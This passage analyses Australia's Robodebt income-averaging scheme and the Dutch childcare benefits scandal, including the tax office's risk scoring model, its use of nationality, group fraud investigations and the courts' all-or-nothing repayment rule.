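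In one of Glenn's case studies, Ms C, a student with several casual jobs, dealt with multiple officials before anyone worked out what she had earned and corrected her debt. She asked for a reassessment on 2 November 2016 and later sent in payslips. In December an officer marked her case as completed by mistake, and she received a letter saying she owed nothing. She went to a Centrelink office to check, and staff told her the letter was wrong and she still owed the debt. DHS did not reduce it until 17 January.

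The OCI handled only part of Centrelink's debt work. In 2016 it sent debt notices to 126,571 people, about 8 per cent of everyone who received a debt notice from DHS that year, and staff continued to handle other kinds of debt manually. DHS also kept people it had identified as vulnerable out of the fully automated process and planned to have staff assist them. This depended on DHS knowing who they were. Ms C's file had no marker identifying her as vulnerable, although she wrote to the minister that she was having suicidal thoughts.

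According to the Royal Commission, DHS managers judged the programme by the number of reviews completed and the savings achieved. By those measures the programme was a success in 2016, and DHS told its minister so. Its briefings that year left out the concerns of its staff.

### Bringing some officers back

After the public criticism at the end of 2016, DHS restored part of the officers' role. From 20 January 2017, its letters included the compliance team's phone number. Under changes introduced in February, officers would take over if a person disputed any part of the assessment, had no payslips or bank statements, or had received some less common kinds of income, such as allowances for expenses. DHS also promised to phone people who had not completed the process after a second reminder.

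The table compares the main tasks at each stage.

| Task | Before July 2015 | July 2015 to mid-2016 | OCI, from July 2016 | From February 2017 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Getting records of fortnightly pay | Officer asks the person, then the employer | The person | The person | The person |
| Assessing what the person provides | Officer | Officer | Software, with an officer for exceptions | Software in simple cases, officer in disputed or complex ones |
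| Dealing with a person who does not reply | Officer asks the employer and averages only if all else fails | Officer averages | Software averages | Phone call, then averaging |

The first row shows the limit of the February changes. Officers again had time to listen, but DHS still did not routinely use its powers to get records from employers. Glenn recommended that it do so when a person had asked for help and had genuinely tried to find the evidence, or could not reasonably be expected to find it. Even if DHS had fully followed this advice, it would not have helped people who never contacted the department.

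Averaging remained the default for those people through the programme's later versions, until the policy changed in November 2019. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Services Australias Income Compliance Report* records the change.

### Was averaging an old practice?

Whether Robodebt departed from existing practice became important in judging the people responsible for it. Morrison told the Royal Commission that officials had told him about an established practice of averaging tax data when a recipient did not respond and there was no other evidence. The Commission found his evidence untrue. In the written briefing he signed in February 2015, officials had described the existing reviews as a labour-intensive process of getting information from recipients and third parties. Four DSS officials also testified that they knew of no longstanding practice of averaging.

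The National Anti-Corruption Commission examined 39 witnesses, including Morrison, in private hearings in 2025 and concluded that the facts had a "different complexion". It found that officers had long averaged wages as a last resort when a thorough investigation did not give them enough information. It traced the use of averaging back more than 30 years and thought that it had apparently led to few overestimates of income. The Commission did not decide whether anyone had told Morrison about the practice before Cabinet approved the proposal, because it did not need to.

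In his 2026 statement, Morrison took these findings to show that his evidence about the practice "was not untrue". They support his claim that a practice existed, but not that officials told him about it. The practice the National Anti-Corruption Commission described was also narrower than his account might suggest, because officers had needed more than a recipient's failure to respond before they started averaging.

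The two inquiries agree more about the history of averaging than about Morrison. The Royal Commission had also accepted that DHS used averaging before Robodebt, though "relatively seldom". By January 2017, DHS had calculated debts from averaged earnings for 76 per cent of people in the OCI. Neither inquiry gives a count of how often officers used averaging before Robodebt, so there is no earlier figure to compare with this one.

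Ryman and his manager, Scott Britton, argued that the old and new uses of averaging were the same in principle, since in both cases DHS averaged only when it had no better information. Both inquiries accepted that the two men honestly believed this. The argument is weak because DHS now did less to find better information before averaging. Previously an officer had asked the person, the employer and, where appropriate, other third parties. Under Robodebt, DHS wrote to the person and, if she did not answer, made no further inquiries.

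The proposal's designers had themselves described this as a change. In a June 2014 minute, Ryman wrote that departmental policy allowed averaging only when neither the recipient nor a third party could provide the information, and that influencing this policy would be an important part of the plan. In a draft of the proposal that December, his branch said the policy would have to change.

Even so, Karen Harfield, who ran DHS's compliance division from March 2016, still wrote to a superior that the method had not changed and that averaging was only a last resort. Under questioning at the Royal Commission, she agreed that this was incorrect and said others had described the method to her that way, according to The New Daily's *robodebt inquiry probes department role* (2022).

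In February 2017, a DHS employee named Taylor emailed the head of the department about a "very dramatic change within the last 18 months" in how compliance staff assessed income, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. Officers were still averaging income by hand in August 2015, 18 months before the email.

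## How the Dutch Tax Administration chose whom to check

The Dutch Benefits office used several methods at once to select files for checking, and an official still reviewed each selected file. A risk classification model scored applications every month, a simple rule picked out large payments, staff entered people they suspected in a fraud register, and an anti-fraud team investigated all the parents linked to one childcare agency. The model is the best documented of these methods, but it probably selected a minority of the victims.

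### How the model scored applications

The office used the model from April 2013 to November 2019 for childcare benefit and, separately, for rent benefit. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021), the junior finance minister responsible for the office, explained how the model worked in a letter to parliament. Once a month, the payment system drew up a draft decision for each claimant, using the latest figures for details such as income and hours of care. Before the office paid out, the model scored each draft from 0 to 1 for the estimated risk that it contained an error. Staff reviewed the new applications and changes with the highest scores.

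The model's official purpose was to catch mistakes early, before a parent had been overpaid for months and owed all the excess back. That was a reasonable aim in a system that pays benefits before checking them. The model played no part in the final calculation after the end of the year.

In 2013, staff trained the model on thousands of past applications that reviewers had judged correct or incorrect. The model identified characteristics that were more common among the incorrect ones, set cut-off values and gave each characteristic a weight. For example, if errors were more frequent when the childcare was over 10 kilometres from the family's home, a longer distance would raise the score. Characteristics typical of correct applications lowered it.

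The training produced a scorecard that listed the points for each indicator. The office applied the card to every application that month and used the total as the risk score. An application needed several unfavourable indicators to get a high score. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90 per cent of applications scored below 0.2.

Mistaken decisions may have distorted the model's later training data. Staff kept adding new examples, including applications that the model had selected. They also reviewed some applications chosen at random, which could reveal errors among people with low scores but could not correct a reviewer's mistake. The junior minister acknowledged that the office had wrongly cut benefits when parents did not send documents, or when it failed to record the documents properly. If the office then counted those applications as incorrect, the model would have learned to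 pick out parents who struggled with paperwork as well as those who claimed too much.

Accounts differ on how many applications went to staff. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) said in its July 2020 report on the use of nationality, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, that staff received the 100 highest-scoring applications each month, based on an employee's statement. The office itself told investigators that it reviewed, in principle, every application scoring above 0.8, plus the highest-scoring ones below that.

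The model made 26,054 childcare selections from 2014 to 2019, an average of about 367 for each month it ran, according to a later count by the office, *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*. The monthly number probably varied, because the office set it according to how many reviewers were available. The average was small compared with the roughly 583,000 households that received childcare benefit.

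### Income, citizenship and other indicators

The model used several dozen indicators. For childcare benefit, some described the care, such as whether a childminder provided it and how far it was from home. Others covered the applicant's income, benefit debts, age, number of children, and whether they had a partner. Applicants who paid little of the childcare costs themselves often got a much higher score, because reviewers had found more errors among such parents. But the state reimbursed the largest share of costs for the poorest families, so this indicator would partly have measured poverty, on top of the indicator for income.

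One indicator recorded whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, and not having it raised the score. The model did not distinguish between other nationalities, and it treated people with Dutch and another nationality the same as people who were only Dutch. On the scorecard for May 2018, the indicator added 8 points for applicants without Dutch citizenship and subtracted 1 point for those with it. The effect of this nine-point difference depended on the application's points from other indicators.

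The office included citizenship in the model in 2013 for two reasons. One was the "Bulgarian fraud", in which a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. The other was that staff believed from experience that applicants without Dutch nationality sometimes had trouble applying and made more mistakes. The model used this expected difficulty to put people forward for inspection, even though it was a good reason to offer them help.

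The indicator lost its predictive value as the model received more examples of correct applications from non-Dutch parents. The office removed it from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the rent model after April 2019. Another indicator, the age of a person's citizen service number, went unnoticed for longer. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2022) told parliament that this indicator could also be linked to nationality. In its own documentation, the office described the indicator's purpose as determining how long someone had been in the country.

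The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens ruled that the citizenship indicator was unlawful and discriminatory. Nationality can matter to entitlement, because a foreign parent must be living in the Netherlands lawfully to qualify. But none of the model's indicators recorded whether a foreign applicant's residence was lawful, so foreign parents who were entitled to the benefit got the same extra points as those who were not. The authority concluded that the office could have used less intrusive information, and that the distinction by nationality was disproportionate to its aim.

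In its reply to Amnesty International, the government argued that using citizenship as a risk factor did not amount to using nationality. This argument is hard to accept because the office determined citizenship from the nationality on record. In December 2021 the data protection authority fined the minister of finance €2.75 million for this use of nationality, for keeping data on the second nationalities of Dutch citizens, and for using nationality when searching for organised fraud.

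### What officials knew about a selected file

Officials did not know why the model had selected a file. Amnesty International calls the model a "black box" because officials reviewed high-risk applications without any explanation of the score. According to the State Secretary for Finance, officials did not know the score either.

Officials did not see the risk scores of the applications they checked, but the office treated those applications as high risk, so selection alone gave officials a reason for suspicion. Without the score, they could not judge how strong that reason was. Hiding the scores may have had one advantage, since officials could not simply defer to a high score such as 0.95.

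If the model selected a mother mainly because her childminder lived 15 kilometres away, an official who knew this could have asked about the distance and learned that the childminder lived near her work. Officials did not have that information, so they had to compare the whole application with the legal requirements and ask for documents wherever something looked wrong. A search through a family's contracts, invoices and payments had a fair chance of finding a gap, and under the all-or-nothing rule a small gap could cost a parent the whole year's benefit. They also could not discount the points for citizenship, or warn the data specialists that an indicator was selecting the wrong people.

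Selection affected parents immediately, but less broadly than Amnesty's account of suspended payments suggests. The office held back the first payment on a new application, sometimes for several months. Parents who already received benefit and had reported a change kept getting the old amount but had to wait for any increase.

After review, the office stopped the benefit in 39 per cent of the childcare selections, reduced it in 24 per cent, left it unchanged in 30 per cent and raised it in 7 per cent. The average benefit before review was €9,971 a year, and the average change across all selections was a cut of €4,488.

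These figures do not show that 63 per cent of the applications were wrong. The office wrote to the parent in 18,306 of the cases and received no evidence in 7,946. In 6,699 cases it stopped the benefit after one letter and no reminder, although some of those parents may have been entitled to the full amount.

### Were the model's cases treated more harshly?

The office later examined whether its staff had been harder on people the model had selected. For *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), employees who had never handled the model's cases reviewed 2,400 files, half of them selected by the model. Two professors oversaw the design and checked the results. For childcare benefit, the comparison group came from a rule called HOTHOR ("high benefit, high risk"), which selected large payments.

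Officials handled the two childcare groups much alike. They phoned the parent or a third party in 96 of the 600 model cases and 77 of the 600 HOTHOR cases. When a parent sent no reply or an incomplete one, officials sent a reminder in 71 of 221 model cases but only 14 of 197 HOTHOR cases. The largest difference that disadvantaged the model group was in how often officials added a flag sending all of a person's future applications and changes to manual review. They added it in 233 model cases and 186 HOTHOR cases. One high score could therefore subject a parent to checks for years, although officials seldom asked for new evidence at the next check.

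The office concluded that it had no indication of harsher treatment. This is a reasonable reading of the childcare figures, but HOTHOR also selected people whom the office considered risky, so similar treatment could mean that officials were equally harsh to both groups. The researchers had also chosen fixed numbers of files for each outcome in each group, such as 100 stopped benefits and 100 increased ones, so the sample cannot show which method led to more stopped benefits. The comparison for rent benefit failed because the chosen group consisted largely of people whom staff had just checked.

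### Whom the model selected

In November 2019 an advisory committee on the benefits system asked for the characteristics of the people with the 1,000 highest childcare scores in one month of that year. The list contained a disproportionate number of people in cities, people without Dutch nationality, single parents, families with an income below €20,000, and families with several children or many hours of care. The office had by then removed citizenship from the childcare model, but people without Dutch nationality were still over-represented.

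The government then compared the people whom staff had reviewed between 2014 and 2019 with everyone receiving the benefit. According to *Overzicht van de analyse op de uitkomsten van het risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, an annex to the results, 23 per cent of the selected childcare applicants had a partner, compared with 86 per cent of all recipients. The selected applicants reported an average income of €14,948, compared with €38,485 for all recipients.

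The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens), which hears discrimination complaints, made the most extensive measurement by descent. Dozens of parents had complained to it but could not prove how the office had selected them. The institute obtained data on all recipients of childcare benefit in 2014 and 2018 and published its analysis in September 2022 as *Vooronderzoek naar de vermeende discriminerende effecten van de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen*.

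The table gives the ratios from *Hadden de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen discriminerende effecten?*, the summary by the institute (College voor de Rechten van de Mens). A ratio of 2 means the office applied the measure to people of foreign descent at twice the rate it did to people of Dutch descent.

| Measure | 2014 | 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checks before the final calculation | 1.6 | 1.19 |
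| HOTHOR, the rule for large payments | 5.60 | 3.52 |
| Risk classification model | 8.39 | 5.74 |
| CAF group investigations | 16.10 | ended in 2018 |
| Label of intent or gross negligence | 6.99 | 5.08 |
| Entry in the FSV fraud register (indication only) | 5.25 | 3.90 |

For all checks together in 2014, the ratio was 2. This was much lower than the ratios for the model and the group investigations, probably because the checks before the final calculation were far more numerous and had a much smaller gap. The ratios also do not show how common a measure was. If the model selected one in 1,000 parents of Dutch descent, a ratio of 8.39 would mean it selected about eight in 1,000 parents of foreign descent.

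### What caused the difference

These ratios show that the office selected people of foreign descent far more often, but not how much of the gap came from the citizenship indicator. HOTHOR selected people by the size of their benefit, without a citizenship indicator, and still had a ratio of 5.60. Families with low incomes receive the highest benefits, so selecting by benefit size would pick out more people of foreign descent if they more often had low incomes. The model also used income. The same effect would help explain why non-Dutch parents were still over-represented in 2019.

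The Staatssecretaris van Financiën also said that selected people differed from the average on many indicators, so most would probably have stayed in the highest-risk group if one characteristic had been different, and that lack of Dutch citizenship could never lead to selection by itself. This is a fair point, but the extra points for lacking citizenship could have moved someone from just below the cut-off to above it. The office considers it impossible to reconstruct the past selections, so most parents will never know whether their nationality made the difference.

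Under Dutch equal treatment law, indirect discrimination can arise when an apparently neutral practice puts one group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. The College voor de Rechten van de Mens (Netherlands Institute for Human Rights) considered the differences between groups large or persistent enough to presume such discrimination. In each individual complaint, the Tax Administration then had to prove that it had not broken the law, for instance by showing an objective justification. The institute's finding was therefore not a ruling that the Tax Administration had discriminated against every complainant. The data protection authority's ruling on the citizenship indicator was more definite, because it concerned what the Tax Administration had put into the model and did not depend on the differences between groups.

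### The fraud register

The Fraud Signalling Facility, or FSV, was a register in which the Tax Administration's staff recorded signs of possible fraud. It contained some 270,000 people and covered taxes as well as benefits, so many of those listed had nothing to do with childcare. Employees could add someone by hand, without an algorithm or proof of fraud.

The Tax Administration switched the register off on 27 February 2020, after an investigation found that the register breached data protection law in several ways. In April 2022 the data protection authority imposed a further fine of €3.7 million over the register. The following month the government went further than the legal findings and acknowledged that the Tax Administration's conduct around the register had involved forms of institutional racism.

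The table's figures for the register are weaker evidence than those for the model. The institute checked whether people who received childcare benefit in 2014 or 2018 appeared in the register, but did not establish whether their claim for that year had put them there. It also did not examine the descent of everyone in the register.

Some people were both selected by the model and entered in the register, but a high score did not usually lead to an entry. In the office's sample of 600 childcare files selected by the model, 17 people were entered in the FSV within a year of the review. In the HOTHOR group, the figure was 24.

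### Investigating whole childcare agencies

The combined anti-fraud team, CAF, began work in 2013 with staff from several parts of the Tax Administration. It looked for "facilitators", people who organised fraud on behalf of others or by using others' names. In childcare, this usually meant the owner of a childcare or childminder agency. The idea was sound, because a dishonest agency can submit false claims for many families, and checking the families one at a time may miss the pattern. The trouble began when the team came to suspect an agency's customers as well as the agency itself.

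An investigation started with a tip, for instance from the police or the municipal health service. According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, typical tips concerned inconsistent childminders' hours, too many children in one home, incomplete contracts, or a series of logins for different people from one internet address. Staff then extracted data on every parent linked to the tip, including income, bank account numbers, family relationships and nationalities. They summarised the results in a "quick scan", often with a table of the nationalities in the group. Participants in a fortnightly meeting decided what to do next. They had no fixed criteria and relied mainly on their experience.

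Staff included nationality because they thought a group of people from the same background might point to organised abuse. In the minutes from March 2018 to April 2019, the authority found no sign that nationality had influenced the next steps. There were no minutes from the earlier years, when the team was most active against parents in cases such as CAF 11.

In two investigations in 2014, the office requested data on everyone of a particular nationality. One of them, "Arena", began with incorrect claims for donation tax deductions from between 120 and 150 people. The claims were sent from an internet address linked to a Ghanaian organisation in Amsterdam, and investigators suspected that someone was exploiting people of Ghanaian nationality. The office then extracted the records of all Ghanaian benefit applicants, of whom 6,047 had applied for childcare benefit. It found no clear link between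 nationality and abuse, and later called the search disproportionate.

Amnesty International describes this as an investigation of all 6,047 people. The Tax Administration maintained that it had taken no further action against applicants of Ghanaian nationality, but the data protection authority could not confirm this. In the other case, "Beilen", two identity numbers from an earlier fraud had become active again. The office searched for all recent Bulgarian applicants for childcare benefit, found 363 and decided to write to 246 whom it considered risky.

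The CAF 11 case exposed the method. The team suspected a childminder agency in Eindhoven of fraud, and in 2014 the Benefits office abruptly stopped childcare benefit for 232 families who used it, without first establishing that each family had done something wrong. The National Ombudsman reported on these families in 2017.

Officials justified treating parents as a group by assuming that about 80 per cent of the parents linked to a suspect agency were abusing the system and 20 per cent were innocent. Even if this "80/20" assumption had been true of CAF 11, the office would have stopped payments to about 46 innocent families out of 232, and it could not have known which ones without examining each file. An official who expected four out of five parents to be guilty could also easily take a missing invoice as confirmation, although an honest parent may well have lost one too.

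The advisory committee that investigated the affair in 2019 called this "institutional bias" and concluded that the office had deliberately sought out the limits of enforcement and crossed them. The families came under suspicion because of the agency they used, not because an algorithm had chosen them. Officials then applied an untested estimate to all of them.

In December 2021 the government told parliament that CAF investigations had not used the model, but it corrected this four months later. A screening team had added the model's risk scores to its assessments of possible abuse and could pass them on to CAF investigators. According to the Tax Administration, the scores added information to an existing tip and did not select the cases. The consultants PwC concluded in 2023 that sharing the scores had not directly led the office to correct or stop anyone's benefits. The scores may still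 have made a group of parents look more suspicious.

### How much of the scandal the model explains

Amnesty International's report is largely about the model, and is probably one reason people often describe the affair as an algorithm scandal. But Amnesty calls the model a "small but important" part of the affair, and lists harsh rules, rigid interpretations of the law and ruthless debt recovery among the other causes. It argues that the model discriminated and that the secrecy around it left parents unable to defend themselves. Both claims can be true even if most victims came under suspicion in another way.

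The 2020 parliamentary report *Unprecedented Injustice* mainly blamed a benefits system that took no account of individuals, an extremely strict application of the law and inadequate legal protection. It did not settle whether the strict approach had affected some groups more than others, so the human rights institute did its own study.

A second parliamentary inquiry, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), reported in February 2024 and was more critical of the model. According to the Benefits office's summary in *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling*, the inquiry criticised the lack of statistically relevant indicators, the lack of any correction for bias, and the spread of unlawfully processed scores. It concluded that the model had led to unequal treatment and stigmatised people. It also found that the office had confused the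 risk of an error with the risk of fraud. The office had built the model to find errors, and a parent who misstates her hours may not intend to cheat.

People the model selected from 2014 to 2019 make up, by a rough estimate, less than a quarter of the affair's recognised victims, and possibly much less. The model selected 20,022 individual childcare claimants in those six years, and by January 2024 the government had provisionally or finally recognised 4,451 of them as victims. The government had already compensated 19,000 parents by June 2021, and the number of recognised victims can only have grown since.

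This estimate has errors in both directions. It leaves out 2013, for which the records are incomplete, and anyone whose score counted against them in a CAF investigation without leading to a selection. It also includes people the model selected but the office harmed in an unrelated check. CAF 11 accounts for 232 families, but there were other group investigations, and the same parent could appear in several of these counts. The FSV listed 270,000 people, but that figure does not show how many were childcare victims.

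In the office's sample of files, excluding those chosen because the parent was a recognised victim, 146 of the 500 childcare claimants selected by the model were victims of the affair, as were 145 of the 500 selected by HOTHOR. The sample was not designed to measure this, but the near-identical results suggest that the danger came less from the model's score than from what officials did with a file after it was selected by any method.

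## How a doubt became a demand for a whole year's benefit

When the Benefits office doubted a claim, it asked the parent to prove that she had paid all her childcare costs for the year. If she could prove only part of them, the office set her benefit for the year at zero and demanded back everything it had paid. The office derived this all-or-nothing rule from several provisions, though no Dutch statute spells it out. The administrative division of the Council of State (Raad van State), the highest court for benefit disputes, accepted the rule from 2011 until October 2019.

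### From a stopped payment to a debt

The office's letters to one parent in the CAF 11 group appear in the Raad van State's *Verslag van de werkgroep juridische reflectie* (2021), a study of the division's case law by its own judges and lawyers. On 15 July 2014 the office told her it intended to stop her payments, without making clear what was wrong. On 21 August it ended the payments as of September. On 21 November it set her benefit for the whole of 2014 at zero, so she also had to repay the money she had received from January to August.

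The law allowed the office to suspend payments on suspicion, but only if it had a concrete reason and notified the parent in writing. She could then challenge the suspension. The office instead used its power to revise the advance, and set it to zero for September to December. It told the division in 2016 that it had done this for technical reasons to do with its systems. The parent therefore lost the protections of a suspension. The August decision mentioned the end of her payments so inconspicuously that the division later excused her for not objecting to it.

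Stopping the payments could itself create a shortfall. In a simplified example, care costs €1,000 a month and the benefit covers €800. The office stops paying in September. The parent keeps her child in care but can afford only her own €200 a month, so she owes €3,200 in unpaid bills by the end of December. Because she has not paid the full year's costs, the all-or-nothing rule requires her to repay the €6,400 in benefit she received before September, even though she spent it properly on childcare.

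Demands often covered several years. From 2005 to 2009 the office mostly just paid out advances. It began checking them more systematically only afterwards, and was still making decisions about those years in 2014. A parent who had kept no records in one year had probably kept none in the others, so the same check could produce a new debt each time. The law set no limit on how far back the office could go. In June 2016 the division restricted it to five years after the end of the benefit year. *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (2021), the Raad van State division's review of its own role, reports that the total could reach many tens of thousands of euros.

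### What a missing €400 could cost

In another simplified example, a year of childcare costs €12,000. The benefit covers 80 per cent, or €9,600, and the parent's own share is €2,400. She can show that she paid €11,600, but she cannot show that she paid the last €400 of her share.

Under a proportional settlement, her benefit is 80 per cent of €11,600, or €9,280, and she repays €320. The all-or-nothing rule requires her to repay all €9,600.

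If C is the year's cost, s the shortfall and r the share that the benefit covers, the two demands are:

- Proportional: r × s
- All-or-nothing: r × C

The full repayment is C ÷ s times the proportional amount, or 30 times in this example. The multiple rises as the shortfall gets smaller, and would be 120 if only €100 were missing. A parent who fell €400 short in each of five years would owe €48,000 instead of €1,600.

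### How the office read the law

The office relied on two statutes, the Childcare Act and the general act on income-dependent benefits, known as the Awir. Four provisions mattered most:

- Under Article 1.7 of the Childcare Act, the benefit depends on the parent's means and on the cost of care in the year, which is the number of hours multiplied by the hourly price, up to a maximum.
- Under Article 1.52 of the same act, childcare takes place on the basis of a written agreement.
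- Under Article 18 of the Awir, parents must supply the information the office needs to decide whether they are entitled to benefit and how much.
- Under Article 26 of the Awir, if a revision leads to an amount to be reclaimed, the parent owes "the amount of the recovery in its entirety".

The office reasonably concluded from the first and third of these that a parent had to show what her childcare had cost over the whole year. But it also treated a parent who could show only part of the cost as having no entitlement at all. Once her entitlement was zero, the whole advance was an overpayment, and Article 26 required her to repay it in full.

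The office also argued that if it reclaimed only the excess, parents could try to profit from overstating their costs without risking a loss. This is a fair point about deliberate overclaiming, but it doesn't justify basing the penalty on the size of the benefit rather than the size of the error. In 2018 a tax adviser, H.A. Elbert, suggested that the office reclaim the excess and, if necessary, add a small administrative charge.

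### From no proof to nearly complete proof

The first appeals that reached the division in 2011 and 2012 mostly concerned parents who could not show that they had paid their childminder anything. In one case, the parents could account for about €1,600 of some €60,000. Some cases involved fraud by parents or by childminder agencies that applied in parents' names. The division accepted the office's strict reading with little explanation.

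The division then applied the same reading to parents who had paid most of their bills. In a case from December 2012, a father owed his childminder €9,275 and had paid €7,276. He argued that he should at least receive benefit for the part he had paid. The division upheld the decision to set his benefit at zero without expressly answering this argument, and cited rulings from cases with little or no proof of payment.

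The division gave a fuller justification in April 2014. A mother had agreed to pay €7,759.20 for the care of her two children in 2009, but paid part of it only in November 2011. She said that she had been short of money and had arranged to pay later. The division reasoned that because her timely payments did not match the agreement, the care had not taken place on the basis of an agreement within the meaning of Article 1.52, so she had no entitlement for 2009. Under this reasoning, a parent who paid part of the bill late could lose the whole year's benefit even if nobody doubted that a childminder had looked after the children.

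The division reasoned partly that the benefit was a contribution to costs, so a parent who paid nothing herself had no costs for the state to contribute to. The working group later pointed out that once the office reclaimed the full advance, the parent did bear the cost, and far more of it than her original share.

By June 2016 the division was dealing with a father who was €296 short on costs of €9,589. The office made an exception for "rounding differences", and he argued that his shortfall, 3 per cent of the costs, was small enough to qualify. The division instead compared the €296 with his own share of the costs, found that it was 23 per cent of that share, and refused. His figures imply a benefit of roughly €8,300. A proportional settlement would have reclaimed about €260 of it. The general administrative law act prohibits decisions whose harm is disproportionate to their purpose, but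 the division held that the benefits legislation left no room to apply that principle.

The table gives the amounts in some of the leading cases, using the Raad van State's account of the rulings.

| Ruling | Costs for the year | Not shown as paid in time | Share of costs | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2012 | €9,275 | €1,999 | 22% | Benefit stays at zero |
| November 2013 | €10,394 | €1,406 | 14% | Benefit stays at zero |
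| June 2016 | €9,589 | €296 | 3% | Benefit stays at zero |
| October 2019, for 2014 | €15,769 | €2,174 | 14% | Office must decide again |
| October 2019, for 2015 | €15,937 | €8,016 | 50% | Office must decide again |

A ruling from January 2018 became better known than any of these because the parent reportedly had to repay thousands of euros over a shortfall of €190. The actual shortfall may have been larger, because the division had left open whether two payments totalling more than €2,000 counted towards that year.

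The district court in Rotterdam disagreed with the division and for some time awarded benefit in proportion to what parents had paid. It wrote to the division to explain why. Judges discussed the letter in February 2014, but the division never replied. Between July 2014 and March 2017, the division ruled for the office in 19 appeals against Rotterdam's decisions, and the court eventually followed the division's approach.

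### The rulings of 23 October 2019

The division softened the rule before abandoning it. In the CAF 11 case of March 2017, it held that the office had stopped the payments unlawfully and must assess the months before and after the stop separately. The parent could keep her benefit for January to August if she had paid for those months. In April 2019 it ruled that the office could not reclaim the full benefit over another small difference, which the tax news site Nextens put at €115.

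On 23 October 2019 the division reversed its position in two rulings. In the first, it reinterpreted Article 1.7 to allow the office to award benefit when a parent had paid only part of her costs. The office therefore had to weigh the interests involved and avoid disproportionate harm. The division explained that the many cases before it had made the financial consequences for parents clear. It also cited the National Ombudsman's report on the 232 families and two reports by a government advisory council, which had warned that the state overestimated how well people could manage their finances.

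The second ruling concerned a mother of five who owed €34,566 for 2010. The benefit had gone straight to a childminder agency, hardly any care had taken place, and a court had convicted two people of offences connected with false benefit applications, including hers. Proportional settlement could do little for her because she had few or no childcare costs to show. The division reinterpreted Article 26 and held that the office could reduce or drop a demand in special circumstances. It found that reclaiming the full amount from the victim of a crime was disproportionate.

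The division did not set the amount itself in either case, but gave the office 26 weeks to make new decisions. It also let the office decide what to do about other parents whose cases the office had already closed.

Some parents would still have owed money under a proportional approach. The parent in the first ruling could not account for half of her 2015 costs, so she would have had to repay about half of that year's benefit. The Raad van State also maintains that parents who could not account for any of their costs would have owed the same under either approach. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the office was right about what those parents could show.

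### Why the division did not change course earlier

The division ruled in about 1,600 childcare benefit cases between 2008 and 2020, and in about 1,000 of them the office had set the benefit at zero. In a 2021 review, the division concluded that it could and should have changed course sooner, and it apologised to parents. It described its strict interpretation as a legal trap of its own making. Once it had decided that the law was mandatory, it could not use proportionality to correct the results.

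Judges and lawyers at the division discussed the rule intensively in 2014 and 2016. Some recalled that colleagues heavily emphasized consistency, and that they found it hard to raise their discomfort with the outcome of a particular case. Consistency matters because two parents with the same facts should get the same result. But it was also a reason to choose the first interpretation more carefully, and the division had fixed its approach in 2011 and 2012, when it had seen relatively few cases.

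Settlements reduced the pressure. From 2015, judges steered the parties towards an agreement in about 100 cases, often after a parent produced more evidence at the hearing. This helped those families, but the division kept no record of the settlements, and the district courts did not know about them. The published rulings made it look as though the office almost always won.

The working group found no case commentary published before 2019 that discussed the all-or-nothing approach. In April 2019 Michiel Scheltema, a professor of administrative law, criticised it in a lecture that several members of the division attended. He gave the example of a parent who could not account for €300 and had to repay €10,000, even though the children had gone to childcare and the benefit had paid for it. According to the working group, the lecture encouraged the division to look for another reading.

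### "Intent or gross negligence"

The division also believed repayment was less harsh than it was. When judges asked about the consequences for parents, the office's representatives regularly replied that it offered payment plans. A parent would pay what she could afford for 24 months, and the office would not collect the rest. In the €9,600 example, a parent who could spare €50 a month would pay €1,200 in total.

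But the office refused such a plan to parents whose debt it attributed to "intent or gross negligence" (*opzet of grove schuld*). A parent with this label still owed the full €9,600, however little she could afford.

To apply the label of intent or gross negligence fairly, an official had to examine what the parent had known and done. The size of the debt would have been a very poor substitute, because under the all-or-nothing rule a parent who was €400 short and a parent who had invented a childminder could both owe €9,600. Any threshold based on the amount owed would have treated them as equally culpable. It would also have applied the label to the parents who most needed an affordable repayment plan.

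The Raad van State reports that the division applied a strict standard for finding intent or gross negligence from its first cases on the subject in 2015. This could protect parents who challenged the office's refusal and pursued the case to the division, but the division did not review refusals that parents accepted.

Even parents without the label did not always get the arrangement that judges had heard about. The office left certain debts out when it calculated what a parent could afford, so some parents on a payment plan still faced enforced collection. The district courts found that in many cases the office had also disregarded the part of a person's income that the law protects from creditors. The judges who decided whether a parent owed the money saw little of this, because disputes about collection went to the civil courts.

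### Did the law force these outcomes?

The parliamentary report *Unprecedented Injustice* criticised the division in December 2020 for its part in the affair. The division's president, Van Ettekoven (2021), replied in a law journal the following month. According to the Raad van State's summary, he argued that the Childcare Act allowed a milder approach but Article 26 of the Awir did not, and that parliament had intended "no mercy" even for small mistakes.

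Parliament bears some of the responsibility. When it debated the Awir, the Council of State's advisory division warned that a scheme on this scale needed a hardship clause, which would have let officials depart from the rules in unfair cases. The government did not follow the advice, and parliament voted down amendments that would have added such a clause. It later rejected a 2014 motion to investigate how harsh the reclaims were and relax them somewhat.

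Article 26, however, requires the parent to pay the whole amount to be reclaimed without specifying how large that amount is. In the €400 example, she could owe the entire €320. Several scholars pointed out after 2019 that the article left the amount open, including Leonard Besselink, who argued that neither the text nor the explanatory notes supported the all-or-nothing rule. The amount depended on the parent's entitlement under the Childcare Act, which has no provision reducing that entitlement to zero for partial payment. Most scholars who wrote about the question thought the division's original reading was wrong, although a minority found it defensible.

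The change of course in 2019 does not by itself prove that the law had always allowed leniency, since a court can stretch a strict statute when the results become intolerable. The scholar Jurgen de Poorter thought the division had done this in the second ruling, where it found discretion in Article 26, and he considered that an emergency measure. But he also thought that Article 1.7 had always allowed a proportional award, and that this would have been enough for parents who had paid most of their costs.

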